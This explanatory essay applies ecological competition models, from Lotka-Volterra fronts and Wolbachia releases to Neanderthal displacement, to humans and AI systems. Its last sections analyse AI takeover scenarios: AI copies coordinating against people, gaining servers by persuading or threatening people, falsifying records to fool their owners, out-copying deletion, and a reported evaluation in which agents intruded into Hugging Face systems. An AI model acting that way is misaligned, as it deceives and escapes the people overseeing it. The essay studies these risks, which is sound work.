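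Kenne (2026), in *Complete characterization of the sign of the wave speed*, proved that when two species differ only in mobility, the more mobile one advances at any strength of competition that gives founder control. Earlier proofs had covered only parts of that range. Kenne shows that the front's speed changes smoothly with mobility and is zero only when the two species are equally mobile, so the front's direction can reverse only at that point. A case with a known exact solution then establishes which species advances. The theorem applies only once a front has formed, and a small group of very mobile newcomers may die out before then.

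Mobility helps only where the land is uniform. Dockery and colleagues (cited by Kenne and by Girardin and Nadin) found that when a territory has good and bad areas, the slower-moving species wins if individuals compete as strongly with the other species as with their own. Fast movers lose because they keep leaving the good areas.

The growth ratio s is on the right-hand side of the condition above, so if a and b stay the same, breeding faster makes it harder for newcomers to advance. Newcomers that breed ten times as fast as residents would have to be more than 5.6 times as mobile. A similar rule holds when competition is less intense. Nothing changes over time at a stationary front, so multiplying the newcomers' mobility and growth rate by the same factor leaves it stationary. The front's direction therefore depends on d and s only through their ratio, and breeding ten times as fast has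 the same effect on it as moving a tenth as much.

As in a well-mixed territory, this reverses if each resident does a fixed amount of harm. Faster breeding then raises a and lowers b. In Girardin and Nadin's limit, newcomers that grow twice as fast need only an eighth as much mobility.

Mobility and breeding speed cannot make up for every difference in competitive strength. Nakamura and Ogiwara (2025), in *Propagation speed of traveling waves for diffusive Lotka-Volterra system with strong competition*, prove that if a is large enough compared with b, the newcomers' front advances whatever the two species' mobilities and growth rates. If a is close enough to 1, the front always retreats. Earlier numerical work they cite puts the limit for certain advance at b² and the limit for certain retreat at √b, though nobody has proved these exact values. When b is 1.5, these limits are 2.25 and about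 1.22. In the example, a is 2, which is between them, so residents that are mobile enough could turn the front back.

### Barriers, trickles and separate patches

A front can also stop permanently. *Spatial Waves of Advance with Bistable Dynamics* (Barton and Turelli, 2011) compares invaders that can grow from rarity with invaders under founder control. The first kind needs only a few migrants to cross a barrier, because they can multiply on the far side. The second needs enough migrants to cross at once to exceed the threshold there. A strip of poor habitat, or a rise in population density on the far side, can keep migration below that level and stop the front.

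The Lotka–Volterra equations show how large a steady flow a full territory can withstand. Let newcomers arrive at a constant rate m, measured as a share of their carrying capacity per unit of time, and let the two species breed equally fast. With a newcomer population of v, the residents settle at 1 − av. The newcomers' rate of change is then

v′ = (ab − 1)v² − (b − 1)v + m

This can equal zero only if m is no more than (b − 1)²/4(ab − 1). Below that limit, the newcomers remain a small minority for as long as the flow continues, but if m exceeds it, they build up until they displace the residents.

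In the example, the limit is about 3.1% of capacity per unit of time. If the territory could support 10,000 newcomers and residents can grow by 2% a year, that is a little over six arrivals a year. The residents would repel 4,900 newcomers who came all at once, but seven a year would eventually displace them. This would take many centuries because seven a year is so close to the limit, and a higher rate would take less time. A single failed invasion is therefore weak evidence that a territory is safe from continual arrivals.

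If the flow between patches stays below the limit, each patch keeps the species that filled it first. Both species can then survive in the region even though they cannot share a patch. The nectar yeasts described earlier may survive this way, with different species in different flowers.

This arrangement is fragile if fires or storms keep emptying patches. Wittmann and Fukami (2018), in *Eco-Evolutionary Buffering*, explain that species tend to reach an empty patch in proportion to how common they are in the region. So the more common species fills more of the empty patches and becomes even more common, until the other disappears. A steady supply of both species from outside would prevent this. Patches that always favour the rarer species would too, because its migrants could keep spreading from them.

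Wittmann and Fukami suggest that evolution can protect the rarer species. In their model, individuals of each species harm those of the other in the same patch, for example with toxins, and some individuals resist this harm but are otherwise less fit. The common species loses its resistance because its members seldom meet the rival, while the rare species keeps its resistance because its members meet the rival constantly.

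If resistance is complete, the rare species can recover when the number of individuals per patch is less than the largest share of reproduction a sensitive individual can lose to harm, divided by the share a resistant individual loses by being resistant. If those shares are 50% and 5%, patches must hold fewer than ten individuals. In larger patches, a lone resistant arrival does too little damage to the residents to make up for its own lost reproduction. The mechanism therefore suits small patches with infrequent movement between them, and both species must contain resistant and sensitive types.

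### Mosquitoes released in large numbers

The clearest field test of pushing a population over such a threshold involves mosquitoes of a single species, with and without the bacterium *Wolbachia*. It lives inside insect cells and passes from mother to offspring. Health researchers release mosquitoes that carry it because some strains make them less able to transmit dengue.

When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, some or all of her eggs fail to hatch. Infected females can mate safely with any male, but they often lay fewer eggs or die younger. If infected females lay 20% fewer eggs and incompatible matings kill every egg, uninfected females produce fewer offspring than infected ones once more than 20% of males carry the bacterium. The infection therefore takes over if it starts above that threshold and dies out if it starts below it.

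Ary Hoffmann and colleagues reported in 2011 that one strain, wMel, had reached nearly all the mosquitoes in two places in northern Australia within a few months of releases. Later field data also indicate that wMel has a threshold of this kind in the wild.

Barton and Turelli show that an infection that passes the threshold in one neighbourhood can spread to the next only if the threshold is below about one half. If it is higher, the infection retreats from the edges of the release area, however large that area is. This matches the rule for fronts between equally fast and mobile competitors. In the example, newcomers take over a well-mixed territory if they start with more than a third of the total population. That threshold is below one half, so their front advances.

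Barton and Turelli also estimate that, for thresholds up to about 35%, a release is large enough if it raises the infected share to at least 60% of the mosquitoes in a circle with a radius of about five times a standard dispersal distance. When incompatible matings kill every egg, that distance is the typical displacement between a mother's birthplace and her daughter's along any one direction. If it is 100 metres, the circle needs a radius of about 500 metres, and with a threshold of 20% the infection would eventually spread outwards at only about 30 metres per generation.

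These releases are good evidence that mass arrival can tip a population from one stable state to another, but weaker evidence about competition between species. The released mosquitoes interbreed with the local ones, so the infection spreads partly through the residents' descendants. People also bred the newcomers in safety and chose how many to release. A newcomer species that had to build its numbers inside the residents' territory would have neither advantage.

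### When one side chooses to attack

In the standard equations, species do each other more harm the more often they meet. In *Civil Wars* (2020), Affili, Dipierro and colleagues instead model a population that seeks out its rivals and decides how hard to attack them. They had human conflicts in mind, but suggest that the equations could also describe a company that spreads computer viruses to ruin a competitor.

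Let x be the number of attackers and y the number of defenders, each as a share of the carrying capacity that the two groups have in common. In slightly changed notation, their equations are

x′ = x(1 − x − y) − hcx

y′ = ρy(1 − x − y) − hx

Here h is the level of aggression, which the attackers can change at any time. The attackers lose c members for each defender lost, counting births the war prevents as well as deaths. The ratio ρ is the defenders' intrinsic growth rate divided by the attackers'.

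Without aggression, a and b would both be 1, so neither group would displace the other. Aggression creates two possible outcomes with a dividing curve between them, much as in founder control. A few attackers in a territory full of defenders die out because they have no room to replace their losses, but a large enough group eliminates the defenders.

If both groups breed equally fast, the attackers win exactly when they start with more than c times as many members as the defenders. The proof takes one line. Divide the attackers' equation by c and subtract it from the defenders', and the two terms for fighting cancel:

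(y − x/c)′ = (1 − x − y)(y − x/c)

The quantity y − x/c therefore never changes sign, whatever the attackers do. If they lose one member for every two they kill, they need more than half as many members as the defenders to win, and a group smaller than that cannot win by fighting harder or choosing a better moment.

Aggression can still deplete the attackers. If hc exceeds 1, they lose members faster than they could replace them even in an empty territory. Suppose 600 attackers fight 1,000 defenders at full intensity and lose one member for every two they kill. The attackers win, but only about 100 survive.

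When one group breeds faster, the number of attackers needed depends on the pace of the war. In a long, low-intensity war in a full territory, fast breeders replace their losses sooner, and the attackers need only just over ρc times as many members as the defenders. If the attackers breed ten times as fast as the defenders and again lose one member for every two they kill, they need just over 5% as many members. In an all-out war neither side has time to breed, so the attackers need more than 50%.

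Attackers who arrive in a territory already full of defenders do best to vary their aggression over time. If the attackers breed faster, overcrowding shrinks their population more quickly than the defenders', so they should attack at full intensity until the crowding is gone and then ease off. With the same numbers as before, this plan works if they start at just over 7% of capacity. If the defenders breed faster, the attackers should wait while overcrowding thins the defenders out, then attack before they can recover. Affili and colleagues prove that if the attackers can win from a given starting point, they can do so with one switch between two levels of aggression.

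This is the clearest case so far in which fast reproduction helps a newcomer against a full territory, but it relies on assumptions that favor the newcomer. Each attacker does the same damage however few defenders remain, although targets should become harder to find. The defenders cannot hide, arm themselves or strike first. Affili and colleagues derived the equations from general principles because they lacked reliable data on such wars. They also started from neutral competition, so residents protected by founder control would presumably be harder to displace.

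Much then depends on c, which the model treats as fixed. Attackers who breed no faster than the defenders, but lose one member for every hundred they kill, need just over 1% as many members as the defenders. If the defenders found a way to kill ten times as many attackers for each member they lost, the attackers would need ten times as many members.

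## Could a small group of modern humans displace a larger Neanderthal population?

In theory, a small group of modern humans could displace a larger Neanderthal population if its culture let the same land support more of its members and its numbers grew before that culture faded. William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki reached this result in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (2016). Neanderthals often come up in arguments about AI, and this is the closest existing model of an outnumbered newcomer displacing an established human population.

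Neanderthals reached Europe 350,000 to 600,000 years ago, according to Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016). Modern humans arrived about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals disappeared within about 5,000 years. Flores's earlier *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction* explained this by assuming that modern humans survived better. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki instead asked whether a difference in culture would be enough to explain the disappearance if the two species were equally intelligent.

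### How culture enters the equations

The two populations compete as in the Lotka–Volterra equations, but their carrying capacities can change. A larger population produces more innovations, which raise its level of culture. A higher level of culture raises the carrying capacity, which lets the population grow.

Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, measure culture by the number of people with some useful skill, such as making small stone blades. For a single region, they keep the two competition equations and in effect add one for the skill, which applies to each species separately:

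df/dt = δ(1 − f) − γf

Here f is the skilled share of the population. Unskilled people discover the skill at rate δ, and skilled people lose it at rate γ. Births don't affect f, because each child copies a randomly chosen member of its own species. Left alone, f settles at δ/(γ + δ). Each species' carrying capacity stays low until the number of skilled people reaches a threshold, then jumps to a high value.

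Suppose, in a scaled-up version of one of Wakano and colleagues' examples, that a region supports 2,000 people of either species at the low level of culture and 5,000 at the high level. Sustaining the high level requires 1,100 skilled people, and in the long run half of each population is skilled, so it takes a population of 2,200. Isolated populations of 2,000 and 5,000 would therefore both stay the same size, even though the people in them are identical.

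Now let the two species share the region, with both competition coefficients at 0.5. If half of each population is skilled from the start, there are four stable outcomes:

| Neanderthals at the start | Modern humans at the start | Final populations |
|---|---|---|
| below 2,200 | below 2,200 | about 1,333 of each |
| below 2,200 | above 2,200 | 5,000 modern humans, no Neanderthals |
| above 2,200 | below 2,200 | 5,000 Neanderthals, no modern humans |
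| above 2,200 | above 2,200 | about 3,333 of each |

In this table, whenever one species drives out the other, the winner started with the larger population. The smaller population can win only if it has more culture than a population its size could sustain.

### A race between growth and forgetting

Suppose 1,400 modern humans, all skilled, arrive among 2,000 Neanderthals. They have more than the 1,100 skilled people they need for the region to support 5,000 of them, so their population grows. As it grows, the skilled share falls towards half.

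If both species can grow by 2% a year when rare, and γ and δ are both 0.4% a year, the newcomers multiply faster than the skill fades. Their population passes 2,200 while their carrying capacity is still high, and the Neanderthals die out. If γ and δ are ten times as high, the number of skilled newcomers drops below 1,100 after about 12 years. The newcomers' carrying capacity then falls to 2,000, and the two species coexist in the region.

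With the slow rates, 1,100 skilled newcomers would be enough to displace the Neanderthals. With the fast rates, it would take about 1,530, and if the skilled share adjusted instantly, it would take 2,200, which is more than the number of Neanderthals.

These newcomers would have to be selected for skill, since only half of the people in their homeland would be skilled. The 2016 model doesn't require this selection because it treats culture as a level, roughly the number of tools and techniques a group has. A small band can therefore have the same level of culture as the large population it left.

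As a rough illustration, suppose the toolkit a population can sustain is proportional to its size, and a band's toolkit shrinks by 0.4% a year, ignoring anything the band invents. The toolkit takes about 200 years to fall from what 5,000 people can sustain to what 2,200 can. In that time, a band of 130 growing by 1.4% a year would pass 2,200. If the toolkit shrinks by 4% a year, the band has only 20 years to reach 2,200 and must start with more than 1,600 people.

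This is why Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki found that a smaller population is more likely to win when populations grow quickly compared with the rate of cultural change. Slow cultural change helps the modern humans because they arrive with a cultural advantage and only have to avoid losing it, and because the Neanderthals would need time to catch up.

According to Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction*, fewer modern humans are also needed if their cultural advantage is larger, or if the model's competition coefficients depend on the cultural gap. In the second case, the more culturally advanced species also does better in each encounter. As it gains ground, its cultural lead widens and its competitive advantage grows. A cultural gap could affect the coefficients through violence, for example. Feldman told Stanford that there was presumably "a lot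 of violence" at the time and that tools could serve destructive purposes.

### How a technical advantage shifts the threshold

With fixed carrying capacities, the species in this example could not show founder control, because the product of their competition coefficients is only 0.25. The feedback between population size and culture creates a similar effect. A few low-culture arrivals in a region with 5,000 high-culture residents of either species face a scaled coefficient of 0.5 × 5,000/2,000, or 1.25, which is above 1, so they dwindle. But 2,000 low-culture Neanderthals have a scaled coefficient of only 0.5 against low-culture arrivals and 0.2 against arrivals who keep a high culture, so they could not have kept modern humans out in either case.

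The Neanderthals in this example therefore never had the protection that founder control gives a resident population. The model shows how newcomers with better techniques can displace residents they would otherwise have coexisted with. This is a weaker result than showing that a small group can displace residents who do have that protection.

The same principle applies even when founder control does protect the resident. Suppose both competition coefficients are 2, the two species breed equally fast, and the territory can support 1,000 of either. It then takes 1,000 newcomers to displace a full resident population, by the threshold formula given earlier. If a new technique lets the territory support 1,500 newcomers, 250 arrivals are enough. At 1,900 the number falls to about 36, and at 2,000 any number is enough.

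A technique that changes encounters between the two groups can also lower the threshold. If it raises the harm each newcomer does from 2 to 3 and lowers the harm each resident does from 2 to 1.5, the threshold again falls from 1,000 to 250, even though the land supports no more newcomers than before.

Residents can undo this by copying the technique. If the territory can then support 1,500 residents too, the threshold rises to 1,500. Wakano and colleagues leave out copying between species, which makes a small initial advantage more decisive than it might otherwise have been.

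### Spreading across a continent

Wakano and colleagues extend the model from one region to a line of regions, with Africa at one end and Eurasia at the other. Modern humans start at the high carrying capacity throughout Africa, and Neanderthals start at the low one throughout Eurasia. Modern humans are few wherever they first arrive in Eurasia, but they have a large population in Africa.

In the example above, modern humans spread in two waves. In the first, a few of them enter Neanderthal land, and each species settles at about 1,333 people per region. This wave moves at 2√(Dr(1 − α)), where D measures how far people wander and α is the competition coefficient. As the two ways of life become more alike, α rises and the wave slows. In the second wave, modern humans reach the high level of culture and the Neanderthals disappear. The first wave usually travels faster, so the two species coexist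 for longer in regions further from where they first met.

The second wave can also move backwards. In this example, that happens if sustaining the high level of culture takes more than about 3,000 people per region, according to an approximate formula from Wakano and colleagues. The advanced population in Africa then collapses, and both species end up living at low density everywhere.

If the competition coefficients are below 0.4 instead of 0.5, some Neanderthals survive the second wave as a minority. Wakano and colleagues suppose that interbreeding would then absorb them. But in this scenario Neanderthals also spread into Africa, so they should have contributed ancestry to Africans as well as Eurasians, a prediction that genetic studies at the time did not support.

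The two species in the model have identical parameters and differ only in their starting conditions, so if the Neanderthals had started with the high culture and the modern humans with the low one, the Neanderthals would have won. Wakano and colleagues concede that it may be "special pleading" to suppose that every modern population started at the high level by chance, and show that it can be enough for some of them to start there. This leaves open why modern humans had the head start in culture.

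### A model with a map and a changing climate

*Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020) tests competition against other causes. Its simulation moves both species across a map as the climate of the last ice age changes, and it includes interbreeding. The abrupt swings in temperature and vegetation between 50,000 and 35,000 years ago did not cause the overall extinction, although they mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe. The simulation produced a realistic extinction only when modern humans were considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

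This supports Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki's view that competition was enough to displace the Neanderthals, but not their account of where modern humans' advantage came from. Timmermann assumes the advantage, which could represent culture, anatomy or anything else that affects how well people find food.

Timmermann said in an announcement from his institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, that the simulations "show clearly" that this was the first major extinction our species caused. That claim is too strong, because the simulations show only which of the causes he included can reproduce the extinction under his assumptions, and other models reproduce it without giving modern humans any advantage.

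### Explanations that need no superior newcomer

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, assume that the two species were equally good competitors and that chance determined which one grew. In their model, modern humans had the advantage because they repeatedly migrated out of Africa. If modern humans died out in Europe, more could arrive, but no more Neanderthals could arrive once they were gone.

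If a continent has room for 1,000 bands, and a randomly chosen band takes over each place that falls vacant, the descendants of a single modern band have a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually filling every place. If modern bands keep arriving, the descendants of one or several of them will eventually fill the continent. This assumes that the two species are evenly matched. Under founder control, each small group would tend to shrink, and replacement could take enormously longer unless enough bands arrived together.

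Feldman co-authored both this model and the 2016 one. Modern humans need a cultural advantage in the 2016 model but no advantage in this one. Both models end with the Neanderthals gone, so we cannot tell from the extinction which is right. The 2016 model shows that a smaller population could have displaced a larger one through culture, but finding out whether it happened that way requires evidence about the conditions each model assumes. Kolodny and Feldman present their model as a null hypothesis that other explanations should have to beat, and they could not reject it for a wide range of parameters.

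Neanderthals might have died out even without competition from modern humans. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, find that inbreeding, the difficulties of living in very small groups, and bad luck could have wiped out a population that was already small. Small numbers could explain why Neanderthals were vulnerable, but not why they survived in Eurasia for more than 300,000 years and then vanished within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe.

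Climate as an explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance has a similar problem. Wakano and colleagues point to evidence that Neanderthal numbers repeatedly recovered when conditions improved, and that in Germany they may have peaked just before modern humans arrived. But climate and competition can work together. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023) links how the two species coexisted to the number of herbivores the land could support, which nearly amounts to climate setting the carrying capacities.

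Interbreeding could have ended the Neanderthals as a separate population without much killing or starvation. Arizona State University's *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change* describes a simulation of 1,500 generations in which both species range more widely each year, so they meet and interbreed more often. The more numerous modern humans eventually absorb the Neanderthals, whereas in the 2016 model a smaller population of modern humans can displace a larger Neanderthal one.

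The philosophers Currie and Meneganzin observe that explanations of the Neanderthals' extinction have followed fashions in palaeontology and archaeology, from competition to climate, disease and, most recently, population size.

### What archaeology and genetics can test

The 2016 model's most basic assumption, that modern humans had the more advanced culture, is disputed. *Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014) reviewed the archaeological record for signs of modern human superiority in areas such as weapons and ways of getting food. Wakano and colleagues list Villa and Roebroeks among the archaeologists who see no substantial difference in cognition or technology and think modern humans won because there were more of them. The model requires a difference in culture, though not in cognition.

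Population size is also a problem for the model. Wakano and colleagues say genetic and archaeological studies suggest, on balance, that modern humans were the more numerous species. A small band of modern humans could still have been outnumbered in the valley it entered, as the 2016 model describes. There is little direct evidence of how many people of each species lived in one valley at one time, so nobody knows whether the smaller population ever displaced the larger one.

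The link between population size and culture is also uncertain. Among recent hunter-gatherers, larger populations do not have more types of tool. Aoki replies that the groups studied may all be near the same stable state, out of the two in the model, in which case larger populations would not necessarily have more types of tool. This defence is fair, but it means that testing the link requires comparing populations on both sides of the threshold.

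Niche overlap is easier to study. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (2008), Banks, d'Errico and colleagues combined data from archaeological sites with simulations of the ancient climate and found that the two species used similar niches. This makes serious competition likely, but it doesn't show that each species suffered more from competition with the other than from competition among its own members, which founder control requires.

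The speed of the advance is a weaker test. Radiocarbon dates suggest that modern humans spread into Neanderthal land at 0.4 to 0.5 kilometres a year. Hunter-gatherers who resettled Europe after the last glacial peak, probably entering empty land, moved at 0.4 to 1.1 kilometres a year. Competition should slow an advance, and Wakano and colleagues note that the lower figures fit the standard Lotka–Volterra model with migration, in which carrying capacities are fixed. But the ranges overlap, and any model with competing residents would predict a similar slowdown.

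Wakano and colleagues' own model makes a more specific prediction, that the two species coexisted for longer in more distant regions, but late Neanderthal survival is not enough to confirm it. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* (2020) reports that Neanderthals lasted in southern Iberia until about 36,000 years ago, several thousand years longer than elsewhere. Modern humans had not settled there before then, so this late survival is not evidence of long coexistence. The first wave of modern humans would also be hard to detect, because the model predicts few people and few of the tools that would identify them.

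Genomes give the firmest evidence that the two species interbred. Kay Prüfer and colleagues, in *The complete genome sequence of a Neanderthal from the Altai Mountains* (2014), put the Neanderthal share of non-African genomes at 1.5 to 2.1%. Such a small share could come from rare interbreeding or from a large modern human population absorbing a much smaller Neanderthal one.

Currat and Excoffier's *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* (2004) shows how a detailed simulation can mislead. In their model, even a little interbreeding at the advancing front would have left modern humans with substantial Neanderthal ancestry. The genetic data then available showed no sign of such ancestry, so they concluded that the two species had interbred rarely or never, probably because hybrids were infertile or unfit. Six years later, researchers sequenced the Neanderthal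 genome and found that the two had interbred.

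## Do humans and AI systems compete in the way the model assumes?

Humans and AI systems do not currently compete in the way the model assumes. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe two species that can each live without the other and that slow each other's growth. AI systems cannot yet live without people, who build and power the computers they run on. People also keep building more of these computers because they find AI useful.

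The equations would fit better if AI systems came to maintain their own hardware and needed land, energy and materials that people were using. Even then, founder control would also require each side to stop the other from using whatever was left over. In the model, humans are the resident and AI systems are the newcomer. No one has measured a, the effect of AI systems on humans, or b, the effect of humans on AI systems.

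### What would count as the AI population?

A program does nothing until a computer runs it, so the closest thing to an individual is a running copy. *Counting AGIs* estimates how many AI systems with general human-level ability could exist at first by dividing the available computing power by the amount each copy needs.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposed that around 2036 someone would train a system able to do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He estimated that the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

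Estimates for hardware that companies are already building fall in the same range. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits AI chip production. They estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Each agent is one continuously running session, so the 1.9 billion would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

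The two estimates measure different things. Karnofsky's assumed one developer's computers running a system that could do any remote job, while Li and Bye's assumes three years of the world's chip production running present models, which cannot do every remote job. Fewer agents are at work now; the market researcher IDC counted 28.6 million active on a typical day in 2025 and expects 79.4 million in 2026 and 2.2 billion in 2030, according to TMTPost's *IDC: Active agents worldwide may exceed 2.2 billion in 2030* (2026).

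A company can assign thousands of copies of an AI system to one task and then stop them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, about as many as 440 people work in a year.

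Hours are a poor measure of useful work, so one could count effective labour instead. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, estimates this for the hardware OpenAI was using to run its models. Comparing a model's output with the speed of human thought gave 80 million workers. Measuring how much output the model needed to complete software tasks, and how long people take to do the same tasks, gave 2.4 to 24 million. Dividing the hardware's computing power by a rough figure for the human brain's gave only 100,000. Epoch AI's overall estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it covers only tasks that AI could already do.

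More copies may also add less labour than their number suggests. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large groups of agents working in parallel greatly increase what AI can do. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none met its standard for employees, according to the summary in *Our latest work*. The Lotka–Volterra equations assume that the thousandth individual has the same effect as the first, which seems doubtful for copies that think alike.

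The AI population could also be measured by the resources that AI systems control. It would then be close to zero, because companies own the chips and can switch them off. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

The choice of unit matters less than this spread suggests. Counting AI systems in teams of ten instead of single copies gives a tenth as many individuals and a tenth of the carrying capacity, but each team does ten times as much harm to people as a single copy, so a stays the same. A similar cancellation leaves b unchanged. So even if AI systems outnumbered people a hundred to one, we couldn't tell from that alone who would win. The outcome depends on a, b and how much of its own carrying capacity each population has filled.

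### What limits the number of copies?

Copying a program is quick, but each running copy needs hardware, and copies already compete for it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write, is growing roughly tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing about 3.4-fold for a model of fixed size. Once all the hardware is in use, faster copying doesn't help, and the number of running copies can rise only as people install more chips or reduce the computing power each copy needs.

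Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, but growth has slowed recently. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year for which Epoch AI has figures. That year, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, according to an index in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

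Electricity use is rising too. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that all the world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the state of New York. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that production could speed up further only if the economy changed dramatically.

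There are two ways to put this growth into the model. One is to treat chips as part of the territory. The AI population then multiplies within hours whenever chips are free, and its carrying capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. Demand for tokens suggests that AI systems already fill most of that capacity.

The other way is to treat a chip as part of the individual, like an animal's body. AI systems then multiply 2.6-fold a year, which makes their growth rate nearly 50 times that of a human population growing by 2% a year. Their carrying capacity is the number that the available energy, land and minerals could support, and they have filled very little of it. If they had filled 1%, they would reach 50% in about four years at the current pace.

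The second version suits a contest better, since AI systems that had to fend for themselves could not count on finding chips and would need to obtain them. But neither growth rate is intrinsic in the model's sense, because both depend on what people build. People are increasing the number of AI systems, much as researchers bred the *Wolbachia* mosquitoes before releasing them, so AI systems would already be numerous if a contest began later.

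Building more power stations for AI systems increases their carrying capacity and lowers b, but making the models more efficient does not lower b. If engineers halve the electricity each copy needs, twice as many copies can run, but each person's electricity use also displaces twice as many copies, so b stays the same. Efficiency could still affect a, because more capable copies running on the same electricity might do people more harm.

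The human carrying capacity is no easier to estimate. Pearl thought the US population would level off at 197 million, while Li and Bye give a figure of 342 million. Technology keeps changing how many people the land can support, and people in rich countries have few children even though food is plentiful. A logistic curve, in which crowding slows growth, describes neither fact well.

### Why sharing land is not enough

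Suppose people can live on 100 units of land and AI systems can use 300, of which 90 suit both. A full AI population would occupy 90% of the land people could use, so a is 0.9. A full human population would occupy 30% of the land AI systems could use, so b is 0.3. Neither side can occupy more than all of the land the other could use, so occupying land cannot by itself raise a or b above 1. The same limit applies to using electricity and chips.

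With these numbers, the model predicts stable coexistence, with AI systems at 96% of their carrying capacity and people at 14% of theirs. If the Earth could support 8 billion people without AI, it would support about 1.1 billion with AI. The final numbers would be the same whichever came first.

Founder control among bacteria usually requires more than a shared food supply, such as a toxin or a change in acidity. Between humans and AI systems, the equivalent would be people shutting AI systems down, or AI systems killing people or making places uninhabitable. Each would have to happen on a large enough scale to stop a small group of the other kind from growing.

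### Would a few people survive in a world full of AI systems?

The value of *a* is above 1 if the last few thousand people, living after AI systems have taken everything they can use, would have too few surviving children to replace themselves.

Competition for paid work is the mildest way this could happen. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour of debugging might cost $50 to $100 if an engineer did it and $1 to $10 if the model GPT-5 did. If people and AI systems both lived only on wages, the rule for two species sharing one food would apply, and whichever could live on less would win. A copy of an AI system needs to earn only enough to pay for its hardware and electricity, so people would lose however long they had been established.

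But people can also support themselves by owning land and companies, collecting taxes or growing their own food, and a government can restrict what AI systems do. At present, the money AI systems earn goes to their owners. Wages could fall a long way without leaving anyone unable to live, so this argument is stronger evidence that people could become poorer than that a is above 1.

AI systems could harm people more directly by damaging the environment. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, sees a reason for hope in the fact that machines don't need some things people do, such as oxygen and organic food, and so would not compete for them. But this also means that AI systems would lose nothing directly if their industry ruined the air or the soil.

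AI systems could also attack. Karnofsky argues that a large enough population of AI systems with only human-level abilities could defeat everyone else by developing weapons, taking over military equipment and recruiting human allies. He assumes for the sake of argument that the systems want to do this and coordinate with one another. On those assumptions a is far above 1, but that result depends mostly on the assumptions.

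Whether copies of an AI model hinder one another less than they hinder people depends on what they are competing for. In a full data centre, an extra copy displaces another copy, not a person. Elsewhere, copies might treat each other well, share what they learn and have no reason to fight, much as a colicin does not kill relatives of the cell that makes it. But copies also share weaknesses, and Lo and Zhao (2026) note in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that they may depend on the same infrastructure, so a single failure can affect many at once.

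AI models also compete with one another, and Lo and Zhao describe them as lineages competing for computing resources, capital and attention. The more they obstruct one another, the fewer AI systems there would be once their numbers stopped growing, and the less total harm they would do to people. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power among AI systems would give people little comfort, because systems whose goals differ from ours might all join forces against us. But if their goals also differ from each other's, some could gain more by siding with people.

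### Could people keep AI systems out?

The AI population has grown from almost nothing in a world full of people because people bought chips for it. In the equations, a newcomer that grows this way has a b below 1, and residents cannot keep it out. However, growth that people supported doesn't show whether b exceeds 1 in a contest. That depends on what would happen to a small group of AI systems that people were trying to get rid of.

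For now people have strong ways to obstruct AI systems, such as cutting the power, withholding chips or seizing a building. Most of the hardware belongs to a few companies, and large data centres are hard to hide. Karnofsky accepts that people could drastically reduce the number of AI copies by attacking or shutting down the sites with most of the servers. But he expects hostile systems to acquire safer sites first, perhaps by persuading or threatening people into renting servers for them, or by falsifying records so that a company believes its copies are doing their jobs.

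According to Lo and Zhao, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is evidence that agents can gain access to other people's hardware, but much weaker evidence that they could stay there while people tried to remove them, and weaker still that they could obtain new hardware when the old wore out.

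Whether faster copying helps an AI system also depends on how people obstruct it. If people control every chip, faster copying is useless because each new copy needs a place that is already taken. But if people can only find and delete copies one at a time, a program that copies itself quickly enough may replace its losses. These two cases correspond to the occupied nest boxes and the fixed amount of harm described earlier.

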